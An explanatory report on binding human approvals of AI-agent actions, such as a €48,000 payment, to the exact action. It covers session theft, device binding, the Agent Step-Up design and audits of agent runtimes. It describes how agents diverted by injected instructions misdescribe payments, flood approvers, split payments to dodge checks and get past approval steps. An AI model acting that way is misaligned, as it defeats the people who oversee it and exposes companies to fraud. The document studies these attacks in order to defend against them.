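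Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft for the Google sessions that DBSC protects. They give no figure and don't explain how they measured it, so the claim supports the design but doesn't show how much theft DBSC prevents. Google has since made DBSC the default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). That protects Ben's Google account, but the coordinator's developers have to add DBSC to their own site.

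Browser support is still patchy. Chrome is adding support on macOS gradually, and Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, found that his Mac was in a test group with the feature switched off. Microsoft (2026) lists DBSC among the additions to Edge 147 but doesn't specify operating systems. The rest of the table relies on Delitz (2025), *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, a page from a company that sells login products. The page's browser support information was last checked on 3 October 2026.

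| Browser | Support for DBSC |
|---|---|
| Chrome on Windows | Available on computers with a suitable security chip |
| Chrome on macOS | Arriving gradually |
| Edge | Listed since version 147, released in April 2026 |
| Firefox | None, and Mozilla's position is negative |
| Safari | None announced |
| Chrome on phones | None announced |

If a browser doesn't support DBSC, the session continues with an ordinary cookie, so a public website can add DBSC without locking anyone out. The payments company could be stricter and accept large approvals only from device-bound sessions, since it can give Ben a suitable laptop. He then wouldn't be able to approve item 417 from his phone.

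The coordinator would also need to confirm that each session is device-bound. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme describes two ways in which sessions at Report URI, a web security service, silently lost this protection or never had it. In the first, the server stored the link to the device with the rest of the session's data. A page that loaded during registration then overwrote that data with an older copy, which erased the link. The session reverted to an ordinary cookie, but the log still showed a successful registration.

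The second problem affected people who arrived through single sign-on. Their browsers left the session cookie out of the registration request because the login had started on another site. The server rejected the request, and Chrome didn't retry it. Many companies would put their coordinator behind single sign-on, so they should test this case.

Report URI also had false alarms. While a browser waited about a second for its new cookie, it sent other requests with the previous one. The server treated the old cookie as stolen and logged the user out. This hardly ever happened on a developer's own computer, where renewal takes milliseconds. Helme fixed the problem by accepting the previous cookie until its normal expiry time. These lessons come from one company's software, but they're a good reason to try DBSC on a few accounts before relying on it for payments.

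### Ending a session early

If someone discovers that Ben's token has leaked, the company has to revoke it everywhere. This is easy if the coordinator looks up the session in its own database at each request, because deleting the entry ends the session at once. It's harder if a central login service issued a signed token that the coordinator can verify without contacting that service. The coordinator can then keep accepting the token until it expires, even if the login service has ended the session.

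The coordinator can check with the login service whether a token is still active, as Bertocci and Campbell describe. Checking at every click would add delay and make the queue depend on the login service. The coordinator could instead check before each large approval, since a handful of checks a day wouldn't be a burden.

The login service can also send a warning. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines signed messages that services send to each other when something about a session changes. A message can report that a session has ended, that someone has changed a password or passkey, or that a laptop no longer meets the company's security rules. If Ben's laptop no longer meets those rules, the coordinator could block his approvals but still let him read the queue.

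CAEP only carries warnings, so someone or something must first notice the theft, both services must support the messages, and the coordinator must act on them. At CircleCI and Okta, noticing the theft took days, so faster messages between services would have made little difference to the total delay. They're more useful after an automatic alert, for instance when security software finds malware on Ben's laptop.

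### Ben's stolen session, hour by hour

Suppose Ben logs in at 09:00 for a 12-hour session, and a thief copies his session token at 10:00 and uses it on another computer. If nothing else stops the thief, the token will work for another 11 hours, until 21:00.

If decisions above €10,000 require a login within the last five minutes, the thief can't approve item 417 at 10:00, because Ben logged in an hour earlier. The thief can still approve smaller payments until 21:00. If Ben logs in again four times that day and the coordinator updates the existing session each time, the thief can also approve large payments for five minutes after each login. That gives the thief 20 minutes instead of 11 hours, but one approval in that time is enough to put through a large fraudulent payment. If the coordinator replaces the token at each login instead, the thief loses all access the first time Ben logs in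 again.

If the token is tied to Ben's laptop and each cookie lasts ten minutes, the thief's copy of the cookie stops working by 10:10 at the latest. Until then, it works for payments of any size.

If revocation takes ten minutes to spread, the time needed to notice the theft matters more than that delay. For a session stolen at 10:00, an alert at 11:00 ends the thief's access at 11:10, after 70 minutes. An alert at 16:00 ends it after more than six hours, and an alert the next morning does not shorten it at all.

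| Defence | Payments up to €10,000 | Payments above €10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 hours | 11 hours |
| Recent login for large payments | 11 hours, or until Ben's next login if that replaces the token | None at first; five minutes after each new login if the token stays the same |
| Token tied to the laptop | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |
| Revocation after an alert at 11:00 | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |
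| All three | Up to 10 minutes | None, if each new login replaces the token |

In this example, device binding does the most to shorten the thief's access, and the recent-login rule does the most to protect item 417. Revocation adds nothing to the last row because the stolen cookie expires long before the alert. The company still needs revocation for Ben's sessions in browsers without DBSC, and for a thief who is still on Ben's laptop.

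### When the thief works from Ben's laptop

The ten-minute limit applies only if the thief takes the token elsewhere. W3C's draft standard *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) excludes attacks by someone who still has access to the user's device. Protected hardware stops malware from copying the private key, but any program running as Ben can probably use the hardware to sign something. Malware could therefore sign each challenge and collect a new cookie every ten minutes. It could also send approvals from Ben's machine, and the coordinator would receive a valid cookie from the correct device.

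Malware that is already on the laptop when Ben logs in can register the session with a key that the thief controls, so the thief can keep renewing the cookie from another computer. Single sign-on gives malware a similar chance later in the day, because many login services don't ask for another login while the user's main session is open. The malware could start a new session with the coordinator in the background and register its own key. W3C's remedy is to make the coordinator's session use the same key as the login service's session, but this works only if the laptop was free of malware when Ben first logged in. Ackerman and colleagues say that Google is also working on tying sessions to keys the company already trusts, such as those in hardware security keys.

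Device binding still makes the thief's work harder if the laptop was clean at login, because the thief has to keep malware running on it and loses access within ten minutes of the malware being removed. W3C also expects malware to be easier to detect when it has to act locally. That is plausible, but CircleCI's antivirus software missed the malware on its engineer's laptop. DBSC would have hindered the intruder from using the session remotely, but perhaps not from taking the same actions from the laptop itself.

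A recent-login rule gives some protection, because malware can't touch Ben's hardware key for him. But the malware can wait until he logs in to approve a genuine payment and then approve another one within the next five minutes. The coordinator could require a new login for every decision, but an ordinary login signature doesn't include the payment details, so malware could still use Ben's login to approve a different payment. To prevent that, his signature would have to cover the payment details too.

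## How can an approval be tied to one exact action?

European banks already have to follow a rule called dynamic linking, under which the code a customer uses to authorise an online payment works only for the amount and payee the customer saw. According to the recitals of the 2018 regulation that introduced it, published on EUR-Lex, the rule is needed because remote electronic payments carry a higher risk of fraud.

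Article 5 in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires the payment provider to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both. The provider may accept the code only for that amount and payee, and any change to either invalidates it. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen, because a code tied to one payment is little help if the screen showed the payer a different one.

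The code for a batch of payments has to cover the total and the payees, but that wording doesn't require it to cover how the total is divided. A code for €48,000 to two suppliers might stay valid if €10,000 moved from one supplier to the other, so an approval queue should cover each payment separately.

Dynamic linking applies to payment providers, not to a company's internal queue, and its two fields are too few for much of what agents do. An email, for example, has body text, attachments and perhaps several recipients. Action binding applies the same idea to every detail of an action.

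### Seven properties of a sound approval

In their October 2026 preprint, Kodathala and colleagues start from two conditions. Someone who has taken over the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. They assume that an attacker controls everything the agent can reach, including its memory, its tools, the chat it uses to talk to people, the computer it runs on and any credentials stored there. A passkey on that computer therefore doesn't count as independent of the agent, however strong it is as a login.

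They derive seven properties from these conditions. One property uses a digest, the short value that the function H calculates from some data, as in a passkey login.

| Property | What it requires | What could happen to item 417 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing the agent controls can read, forge, give, cover up or replay the approval | The agent asks for approval in a chat and answers "yes" itself |
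| Action binding | The action that runs has the same digest that the approver's device signed | Ben approves €48,000 and €84,000 leaves the account |
| Single use | Each approval expires and releases at most one action | The supplier receives €48,000 twice |
| Trusted display | Trusted code builds the screen from the action itself, apart from one area labelled as the agent's explanation, and different actions look different | Ben reads a description of some other payment |
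| Non-repudiation | Anyone with the approver's public key can check that his device signed this action | Ben denies the approval, and the company has only an entry in its own database |
| Limited scope | A standing approval covers only actions that match it in every detail, except details it leaves open within a stated limit | An approval for one supplier releases a payment to another |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't obtain an approval by asking over and over | Ben refuses 20 requests and accepts the next one by mistake |

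These properties don't show that Ben is allowed to approve €48,000. Kodathala and colleagues have in mind an agent whose owner approves its actions, so a company with several approvers still has to check roles, limits and conflicts of interest.

### Item 417 in Agent Step-Up

Agent Step-Up is the design that Kodathala and colleagues built to have all seven properties. They say openly that its ingredients are old, and they use it mainly as a yardstick for other designs. A service called the gateway does the coordinator's work. It runs on a separate computer from the agent, and it alone holds the credentials for making payments. Item 417 would pass through it like this:

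1. The payment agent sends the gateway a request to pay €48,000, with an explanation if it has one.
2. The gateway rewrites the request in a standard form, Δ, and leaves the explanation out of it.
3. It computes the digest *h* = H(Δ).
4. Its policy can allow the action, refuse it or ask a person. For item 417 it asks Ben. It stores Δ and gives the agent only an approval number.
5. Ben opens the approval page on his phone. The gateway builds the page from Δ and sends it to him directly, without going through the agent.
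6. His passkey signs a challenge that contains *h*.
7. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
8. The agent comes back with the approval number. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored Δ.

The standard form matters because two programs can write the same payment differently, for example with the fields in another order, and would then get different digests. A simplified version of Δ might look like this:

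```
{"account":"SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT-1","amount":"48000.00","currency":"EUR",
 "expires":"12:00","requester":"payment-agent","tool":"pay_supplier"}
```

The gateway also has a fixed list of fields for each tool. It rejects any request with an unknown field and allows only one amount and one currency per payment, so Ben cannot see one amount while the payment software uses another.

For an ordinary passkey login, the server sends a random challenge. Agent Step-Up calculates the challenge instead:

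*c* = H(label, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*)

The label marks this as an approval, *id* is the approval number, and *n* is a random value that the gateway uses once. *g* is the digest of the standing approval if Ben also grants one, and is empty otherwise. Ben's phone signs *c* just as it would sign a login challenge, so the company doesn't need special hardware. The computation takes a few milliseconds on a laptop.

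In this design, the gateway writes a standing approval from the action Ben has just approved. Only the amount, up to a cap, and short free text can vary, while the recipient and the account stay fixed. The approval covers one tool in one session, and it has an expiry time and limits on the number of uses and the total amount. Ben couldn't use it for the monthly office rent if the agent's session ends before the next payment is due, so a company that wants standing approvals for such payments would have to relax the session limit.

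### Why €84,000 needs a new approval

Suppose that after Ben approves, someone changes the amount in item 417 from €48,000 to €84,000 and leaves everything else alone. Call the changed version Δ′.

The digest of Δ′ is *h*′, which differs from *h*. H is SHA-256, a standard hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Because the challenge is calculated from the digest, the challenge for Δ′ is *c*′, which differs from *c*. Ben's phone signed data containing *c*, so the signature fails when the gateway checks it against *c*′. Only the private key in Ben's phone could make a signature that passes.

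The gateway pays from the stored Δ, so a new amount from the agent has no effect on the payment. If the agent sends the approval number with different details, the digests differ, and the gateway returns an error and pays nothing. The same happens if Ben himself corrects the amount, because his correction creates a new action and he has to sign again.

In a variant of the design, the gateway issues a short-lived signed token containing *h*, and the payment system checks it before paying. In Ganesan's design, the service that performs the action itself checks the approver's signature. This suits a company that doesn't want to rely on its coordinator alone, though he has not yet built a full implementation.

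A digest protects only what goes into it. The gateway has to look up the account number before Ben sees the item and include it in Δ, so that an edit to the supplier file can't redirect an approved payment. A digest also can't detect a change in circumstances, such as the used-up reserve in Deng and colleagues' simulated bank, so the coordinator has to check such conditions again just before it pays.

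The check must also run on every route to an approval. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (2026), a design note from a project that makes website management software, describes a case where it didn't. One approval screen contained the code that compared the approved step with the one the reviewer had seen. A second screen led to the same approval function but supplied no digest to compare. Putting the comparison in the shared function avoids this, because no screen can then skip it.

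### What the proofs establish

Kodathala and colleagues checked a model of their protocol with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security claim for any number of sessions or finds an attack that breaks it. The attacker in the model chooses every request and every explanation, and sees everything the gateway sends back. Tamarin gave the expected result for all 53 statements. For many of them, the expected result was an attack rather than a proof, because they concern weaker designs or deliberately omit an assumption.

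The main result is that an action runs only if the approver approved that action beforehand. It depends on three assumptions:

- The approver decides from the trusted part of the page, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the holder of the device can register the approver's first passkey.
- The page shows the same action that the device signs. A passkey doesn't display what it signs, so the page could in principle show something else.

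When the researchers removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. Without the first, Ben might read "pay our usual supplier" in the agent's explanation and approve a payment to somebody else. His signature would be valid for a payment he never meant to make. Even with none of the three, each approval is still limited to one action.

The model omits the free text that a standing approval can leave open. It also covers only the protocol, so the proofs can't detect any mistakes in the gateway's code, which is about 5,600 lines of Python. The project has 410 automated test functions to check for such mistakes.

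### Microsoft's design and the OAuth alternative

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source security software for agents. Microsoft lists approval workflows with a quorum, meaning a minimum number of approvers, as the defence against agents that exploit people's trust. A quorum is a weak defence if all the approvers read the same false description. ADR 0030, a design decision the project accepted in June, adds a more useful defence by tying each approval to a digest of the whole action.

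Kodathala and colleagues ran this design and call it the strongest they tested from outside their own project. When they changed an action after approval, the software refused to run it. The software accepts each approval for only one execution, blocks the action if a check fails, and doesn't accept a language model's output where the rules require a person. But the approver doesn't sign the digest, and the design leaves the approval screen to whoever installs the software. It also doesn't limit requests, and the researchers could open 50 at once.

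They found a smaller problem with numbers. The software writes decimal numbers the way the Python programming language does, which can differ from the standard form. For instance, Python may write 48000.0 where the standard form has 48000, and a checking program in another language would then calculate a different digest. Three of five sample numbers had this problem. It causes genuine approvals to be refused but never causes a false one to be accepted. Storing amounts as whole cents avoids it.

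A company that already has a central login service might prefer to build on OAuth. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies how an application can ask for a user's consent on another device. For item 417, the coordinator would send the login service a request that names Ben. The service would contact his phone, and after he agreed, the coordinator would receive an access token.

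The request can include a short message to show on both screens, such as a matching code, so Ben can tell that the prompt on his phone belongs to the item on his computer. The message is too short to describe a payment properly, but a second standard, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), defines a structured field for the details of a request. One of its examples is a bank transfer with an amount, a currency, and the creditor's name and account. An application can put this field in a backchannel request. The login service then asks for consent based on those details and attaches them to the token.

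If someone then tried to pay €84,000 with Ben's token, the payment system could detect that the token is for €48,000. The system has to make this comparison itself, and Lodderstedt and colleagues define no standard way to compare two sets of details, because their meaning depends on the application. For one payment, the comparison is simple because the amount, currency and account must all be equal. The payment system would also have to record that it has used the token, or the supplier might be paid twice.

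| | Agent Step-Up | Microsoft's design | Backchannel request with payment details |
|---|---|---|---|
| What links the approval to €48,000 | A digest that Ben's passkey signs | A digest stored with the approval | Details attached to an access token |
| Approver's signature over the action | Yes | No | No |
| Source of the text Ben reads | The gateway, from the stored action | Left to the installer | The login service, from details the coordinator sends |
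| What prevents a second payment | The gateway uses up the approval | The software uses up the approval | The payment system has to keep track |
| Limit on repeated requests | Built in | Left to the installer | An optional secret code that Ben must supply before the service contacts his phone |

The OAuth route is probably the easiest to buy, since Kodathala and colleagues note that the login company Auth0 already offers it for agents. Its main weakness for item 417 is that Ben doesn't sign the approval with his own key, so the company's evidence is a token from its login service. A common format for signed approvals may come later. The IETF draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), which is not a standard, proposes a receipt in which the approver signs the exact action and which other organisations can check.

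### What developers get by default

Many companies will use the approval feature of an agent runtime instead of any of these designs. A runtime is the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and pauses when a person has to answer. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They tested nine, using a stand-in for the language model so that the model's output couldn't affect the results, and reviewed the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Of the nine, smolagents has no approval feature, while CrewAI and AutoGen have two each.

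To test action binding, the researchers tried to change an action between approval and execution. They tried this both as someone who can call the runtime's function for resuming a paused run and as someone who can edit the database that stores the paused run, as Dev can at the payments company. A mechanism passed if neither could change the action, and passed in part if only the database editor could. They could measure this for eight mechanisms, of which three passed, one passed in part and four failed.

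| Approval mechanism | Action binding | Single use | Limit on floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Passed | In part | None |
| AutoGen, code approval | Passed | Passed | Not tested |
| MCP Python SDK | Passed | Not applicable | None |
| Google ADK | In part | In part | None |
| LangGraph | Failed | In part | None |
| Agno | Failed | In part | None |
| Pydantic AI | Failed | In part | None |
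| CrewAI, check before a tool call | Failed, with low severity | Passed | Not tested |

In the five mechanisms marked "in part" for single use, an approval worked only once in normal operation, but it worked again if someone restored an earlier saved state of the run. Restoring a saved state is a routine way to recover from a crash, so a company could pay a supplier twice even with no attacker involved.

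The researchers could measure flooding in seven mechanisms, and none of them limited the number of requests. The seventh, AutoGen's general feature for asking a person, is not in the table. In five runtimes, the model sent the user 20 approval requests in a single turn. By the researchers' reading of the software, none of the runtimes produces a signed record that a third party could verify. They store an approval as a flag that anyone who can edit the database can set.

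Updating the software doesn't necessarily fix the binding problem. Earlier research had reported it in Agno up to version 3.0.9, and the same test still reproduced it in 3.1.3, the latest version the researchers tried.

Software that passes a test for binding an approval to one action may still not show the approver what that action is. The MCP software keeps the details of the action on the server, where the agent can't change them, but it forwards whatever text the server writes for the approver. In one test, a payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to another account produced identical approval requests. Under the MCP specification, developers should use a different mode for sensitive requests, so the problem matters most where they haven't done so.

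The audit covers each runtime's documented approval feature, not finished products, where a careful team can add the missing checks. Kodathala and colleagues describe their results as observations about designs, not vulnerabilities in live services. They didn't test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, which are proprietary. They also didn't contact the maintainers of the projects they criticise, who may dispute some of the findings.

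### When the agent describes the payment falsely

Binding an approval to one exact payment doesn't help if Ben approves the wrong payment. In the summary of a talk for an OWASP conference, Vajha (2026) warns that approval screens can become "misleading security boundaries" when a person approves a summary of a call without seeing its full details. In many products, the agent writes the summary that the person sees.

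The approval page in Agent Step-Up takes its facts from Δ. It lists every recipient in the title, flags those the user has never dealt with, marks invisible characters, and separates field names chosen by the agent from the gateway's own labels. The agent's explanation is collapsed at the bottom, under a warning that it may be false.

The page must also display the same details that the signature covers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties an approval to the merchant's identifier, but its sample screen shows a name that the merchant chooses, so two different payees can look the same. For item 417, Ben should see the account number and whether the company has paid it before.

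Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of the display with AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks containing hidden instructions meant to divert an agent. They made 609 pairs, each with a user's task and a hostile instruction. The agent requested the hostile action but described the user's task. When the approver saw only this description, the hostile action succeeded 54% of the time. With the trusted display, it succeeded 3% of the time, only in cases where the policy allowed the action without anyone's approval.

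The approver in that test was a program that compared the whole page with what the task should produce. The researchers call it better than any person, so the 3% is a best case. When they simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is visible, the trusted display made no difference, and the attacks still succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. On these figures, the payments company should leave the explanation off the page for large payments unless its approvers need it.

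The same tests can be used to compare the full page with a display that shows only the payee and amount, the two fields in the European rule. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the ideal approver, 1% of attacks succeeded with the short display and none with the full page. Across all the tasks, with a less perfect simulated approver and an agent that described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks got past the short display and 6% got past the full one. The gap arose because the harm was often in the text of an email or in an extra recipient, which the short display left out. Showing two fields may be enough for item 417, but not for an agent that also writes to suppliers.

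No people took part in these experiments. The simulated approvers overlook differences at rates the researchers chose, so the results can show that one display gives an approver more to notice than another, but not how often Ben would notice the differences. Each simulated attack also used one fixed technique, while a determined attacker would try several. Binding an approval to an action depends much less on such assumptions. In the tests where an attacker changed the action after approval, reused the approval or extended it to a new recipient, every attempt succeeded when the approval wasn't tied to an action, and none succeeded against Agent Step-Up.

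Even with a perfect display, a person can approve a harmful action, such as paying a convincing false invoice. Kodathala and colleagues leave this case out of their study. Vajha would also have reviewers look at the source data, the agent's earlier steps and the effects of the action. The payments company could display the original invoice and the matching purchase order beside the payment details, which would give Ben some chance of spotting the fraud.

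### Language models as approvers

Some deployed agents send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine companies 34 requests, of which 23 contained an attack and 11 were harmless but looked slightly odd. Each model saw the user's original instruction with either the agent's description or the trusted display.

The models refused 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted display. Every model improved, and the weakest refused 90% with the trusted display. In one case, the agent's description of an email left out a second recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they read the description, and all 15 refused it when the trusted display listed both addresses.

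The description sometimes contained no trace of the attack, so even a more capable model couldn't have detected it from the description. That makes the improvement believable despite the small number of test cases. The models did worst, at 88%, where a false value was visible but plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped. Ben could easily miss a swap like that in a long account number, so the software should compare the number with the supplier file instead of relying on someone to notice.

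The trusted display also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, whereas they had refused none when judging from the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from the test's design. The researchers had put a placeholder where the text of a message should be, and 88 of the 103 refusals mentioned it. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 39%, so a company should use its own invoices to test the model it plans to use.

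Removing the agent's explanation from the page changed at most two of the 34 decisions for any model, but it made a large difference for the simulated approver who trusts the agent. Nobody has shown whether Ben resembles the models or the simulated approver.

A model that reads the trusted display could help by checking item 417 before Ben sees it and warning him about any mismatch. It shouldn't answer through his account, because that would produce forged decisions like those at Manji's company. If the company lets a model decide small payments, the decision record should name the model.

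### Flooding

An agent that can ask as often as it likes only has to deceive Ben once. In the simulation, an agent could make up to 30 different harmful requests in one session, and without limits, one of them always got through.

Agent Step-Up allows one open request per session and three per user. It merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute in a session, and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of the simulated sessions, depending on the settings.

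The limits reduce the number of attempts the agent can make, but they don't make Ben more careful with each one. Suppose he wrongly accepts one harmful request in five, which is how often the simulated approver misses some kinds of difference. If the agent can make three attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With 30 attempts, it would be 99.9%. To bring the risk from three attempts below 5%, Ben would have to miss fewer than 1.7% of harmful requests.

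The company could lock the agent out after one large payment is refused and have someone find out why the agent requested it. Some suppliers would then have to wait whenever the agent makes an honest mistake, which seems acceptable for payments above €10,000. The rule would be too strict for Ana's small invoices, where refusals are probably routine.

An agent can also avoid an approval request by splitting a payment into amounts too small to need one. By default, Agent Step-Up asks for approval again once a user's agents have taken five actions or spent $200 within ten minutes. In the simulation, splitting always worked without this rule and failed with it. An agent could still spread its payments over a week, so the payments company should also add up what it pays each supplier over a longer period.

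Asking about more actions isn't always safer, because a tired approver reads less. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each question made the approver more likely to approve the next action carelessly. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gateway asked about nothing, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. In that last case, most successful attacks used actions that the gateway didn't ask about. The ranking of these policies depends on how quickly the approver is assumed to tire, so the payments company can't use these figures to work out how many questions Ben can handle. It could measure that itself by occasionally putting a harmless test payment with an obvious error into his queue and recording whether he refuses it.

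## Can an approval be trusted if the approver's computer is compromised?

Signing the exact payment protects item 417 only if Ben sees that payment before he signs. If malware, or an AI agent that has got past its restrictions, controls his laptop, it could show him a payment of €48,000 while his hardware key signs an approval for €84,000. The signature would be valid and the payment within Ben's limit.

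Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) work out in *I-HITL* when a service can still rely on an approval if the approver's computer is compromised. The title stands for "inalienable human in the loop", an approval step that an agent can't take away from the person. In the experiment that motivates the paper, approval codes were sent to a channel the agent could reach, and nine of ten models got through the approval step without the human in at least one of 20 runs.

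### A laptop between Ben and the coordinator

The model starts with three parties: a human (Ben), a service (the coordinator) and a computer between them (Ben's laptop). Everything Ben and the coordinator send each other passes through the laptop. The agent controls the laptop completely, so it can read, change, invent or hold back any message. The coordinator is honest and carries out exactly what Ben approved. The agent can't physically press a button or touch a fingerprint sensor.

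It is pessimistic to assume that the agent controls the whole computer. Breckenridge and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that agents have escaped from restricted environments and that language models can find unknown flaws in operating systems. The assumption applies equally to ordinary malware, such as the program on the CircleCI engineer's machine, so it is relevant even if the payments company's agent runs on a server and never touches Ben's laptop.

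An approval protocol has three parts. Enroll gives the coordinator a value *vk* for checking Ben's approvals. Approve(*m*) produces a proof *π* that Ben approved the action *m*. Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*) returns 1 if the coordinator should accept the proof and 0 otherwise. Approved(*m*) = 1 means that Ben received a request for *m* and said yes.

A useful protocol needs two properties:

- **Completeness.** If everyone follows the protocol, the agent doesn't interfere and Ben approves *m*, then Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*) = 1.
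- **Approval-binding.** Whatever the agent does, if it can produce an action *m*\* and a proof *π*\* with Verify(*vk*, *m*\*, *π*\*) = 1, then Approved(*m*\*) = 1.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A coordinator that accepts everything is complete, and one that rejects everything is approval-binding.

### Why the laptop can stand in for Ben

According to Theorem 4 in the paper, no protocol can have both properties if everything passes through the compromised laptop. To prove it, suppose that a protocol is complete. The agent can then defeat it as follows:

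1. It runs a simulated Ben on the laptop, which follows the same instructions that the protocol gives the real Ben.
2. During enrolment, it delivers every message meant for Ben to the simulation and sends the simulation's replies to the coordinator.
3. It asks for approval of a payment *m* and has the simulation answer yes.
4. The coordinator receives the same kind of messages as it would from an honest Ben on a clean laptop. Because the protocol is complete, the coordinator has to accept them.
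5. The real Ben never saw the request, so Approved(*m*) = 0 and the protocol isn't approval-binding.

The coordinator can't avoid this by asking harder questions, because the simulation can produce any answer Ben could give through the laptop. The theorem holds even if Ben can do cryptography in his head.

A password doesn't solve the problem in this model, because nobody starts with a secret. If Ben chooses a password during enrolment, the agent can enrol one of its own instead. The theorem doesn't cover a password agreed in person before the laptop was compromised, but such a password would help only until Ben first typed it in.

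The argument adapts one from *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, in which Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015) studied people who use a compromised computer for online banking or internet voting. They also added a trusted device, which could be as simple as a printed sheet of codes. Their device can share keys with the server from the start. Breckenridge and colleagues assume no shared keys, so they also have to explain how the coordinator comes to trust the device.

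### What a separate device needs

By Theorem 7, adding a trusted device solves the problem exactly when the device is outside the agent's control and has a suitable connection to Ben and another to the coordinator.

The theorem distinguishes two ways to protect a channel. On a confidential channel, the agent can't read the messages. On an authentic channel, it can read them but can't change them or add its own. A secure channel has both protections. Write H for the human, T for the trusted device and S for the service, so that TH is the channel from the device to the human. A complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

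- TH is confidential or secure, or HT is authentic or secure.
- ST is confidential or secure, or TS is authentic or secure.

Either the device must be able to show Ben something the agent can't read, or Ben must be able to give the device input the agent can't forge. The same choice applies to the link between the device and the coordinator.

If the first condition fails, the agent can impersonate Ben to the device. If the second fails, it can impersonate the device to the coordinator. When both hold, the remaining messages can safely travel through the compromised laptop. The agent can still block them, so the theorem guarantees protection against false approvals but not that the supplier gets paid.

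The proof assumes that signatures cannot be forged and random secrets cannot be guessed. This is a normal simplification, but it means that the theorem does not cover programming errors in a real product.

### Item 417 on Ben's phone

Suppose Ben's phone is the trusted device. It has an app that can display a payment and sign it after checking his fingerprint. He enrols the phone once:

1. The coordinator sends the app a random challenge.
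2. The phone creates a private key *sk* and a matching public key *vk*. The private key stays in protected hardware.
3. The phone sends *vk* to the coordinator with an attestation that a genuine copy of the app on a genuine phone created this key in answer to this challenge.
4. The coordinator checks the evidence and stores *vk* under Ben's name.

Later, item 417 needs a decision. Let *m* be "Item 417: pay €48,000 to SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT-1", followed by a random number that the coordinator will accept only once. The model does not cover replayed approvals, so the random number is needed to prevent a second payment.

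1. The coordinator sends *m* towards the phone, possibly through the laptop.
2. The phone displays *m*.
3. Ben reads it and touches the fingerprint sensor.
4. The phone calculates *π* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) and sends it back.
5. The coordinator checks that *π* is a valid signature over *m* under *vk*, then releases the payment.

If the agent changes the amount to €84,000 before the request reaches the phone, Ben sees €84,000 and can refuse. If it changes the amount after he signs, the signature no longer matches.

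This example relies on an authentic channel from Ben to the phone. The theorem also allows a version in which the phone has a private screen but no trustworthy button. The phone would show Ben the payment with a fresh code, and he would type the code into his laptop. The agent would then learn the code, but the phone would accept it only for that payment, whereas an ordinary login code isn't tied to one action.

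### Attestation and copyable keys

Without attestation, the coordinator cannot tell whether a public key came from Ben's phone or from software on his laptop. If the agent enrols its own key in Ben's name, every approval it signs will pass the check. Securing the phone does not prevent this, because the coordinator is checking approvals against the agent's key.

Kodathala and colleagues' Agent Step-Up protects enrolment differently, by requiring a one-time token, delivered outside the agent's reach, before someone can register a first passkey. This works if Ben keeps the token away from the agent. But the token doesn't prove where the key is stored, and Ben could give the token to an agent if he wanted it to approve payments for him.

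Breckenridge and colleagues consider that someone might hand approval to an agent for convenience, as Manji did with his coding agent, or to be able to blame the agent later. They therefore define two levels of protection. A weak protocol works if the human is honest, while a strong one also works if the human tries to delegate approval to the agent.

A private key that can be copied is enough only for the weak level. Ben could export it from his phone and give it to the agent, which could then sign payments without him. The attestation would still be accurate, since his phone created the key, but the signatures would no longer show who approved a payment. Ben could disown any payment by saying the agent signed it, and the coordinator couldn't disprove this.

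| Ben's key | Ben is honest | Ben tries to delegate to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attestation | Not enough | Not enough |
| Attestation, but Ben can copy the key | Enough | Not enough |
| Attestation that also shows Ben can't copy the key | Enough | Enough |

The table covers only the connection between the phone and the coordinator. The phone also needs a suitable connection to Ben.

### Which devices qualify

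Breckenridge and colleagues apply these tests to devices and methods that people already use.

| Device or method | Protection | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a security token with a screen and keypad | Strong | It displays the action, and its attested key can't be copied |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax, with an app built for the purpose | Strong | The same |
| Countersign, the paper's own phone app | Strong | The same, if the phone's operating system is intact |
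| Ledger Nano X, with a key derived from its recovery phrase | Weak | The owner can copy the key |
| FIDO2 security key without a screen | Neither | It can't show what it is signing |
| Push-approval app | Neither | The service gets no proof that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app |
| World app, which proves that a user is a unique person | Neither | Software can imitate the tap that confirms a request |
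| Authenticator app that generates codes | Neither | A code isn't tied to an action, and the secret behind it can be copied |
| Texted or emailed code | Neither | The agent may be able to read it, and it isn't tied to an action |

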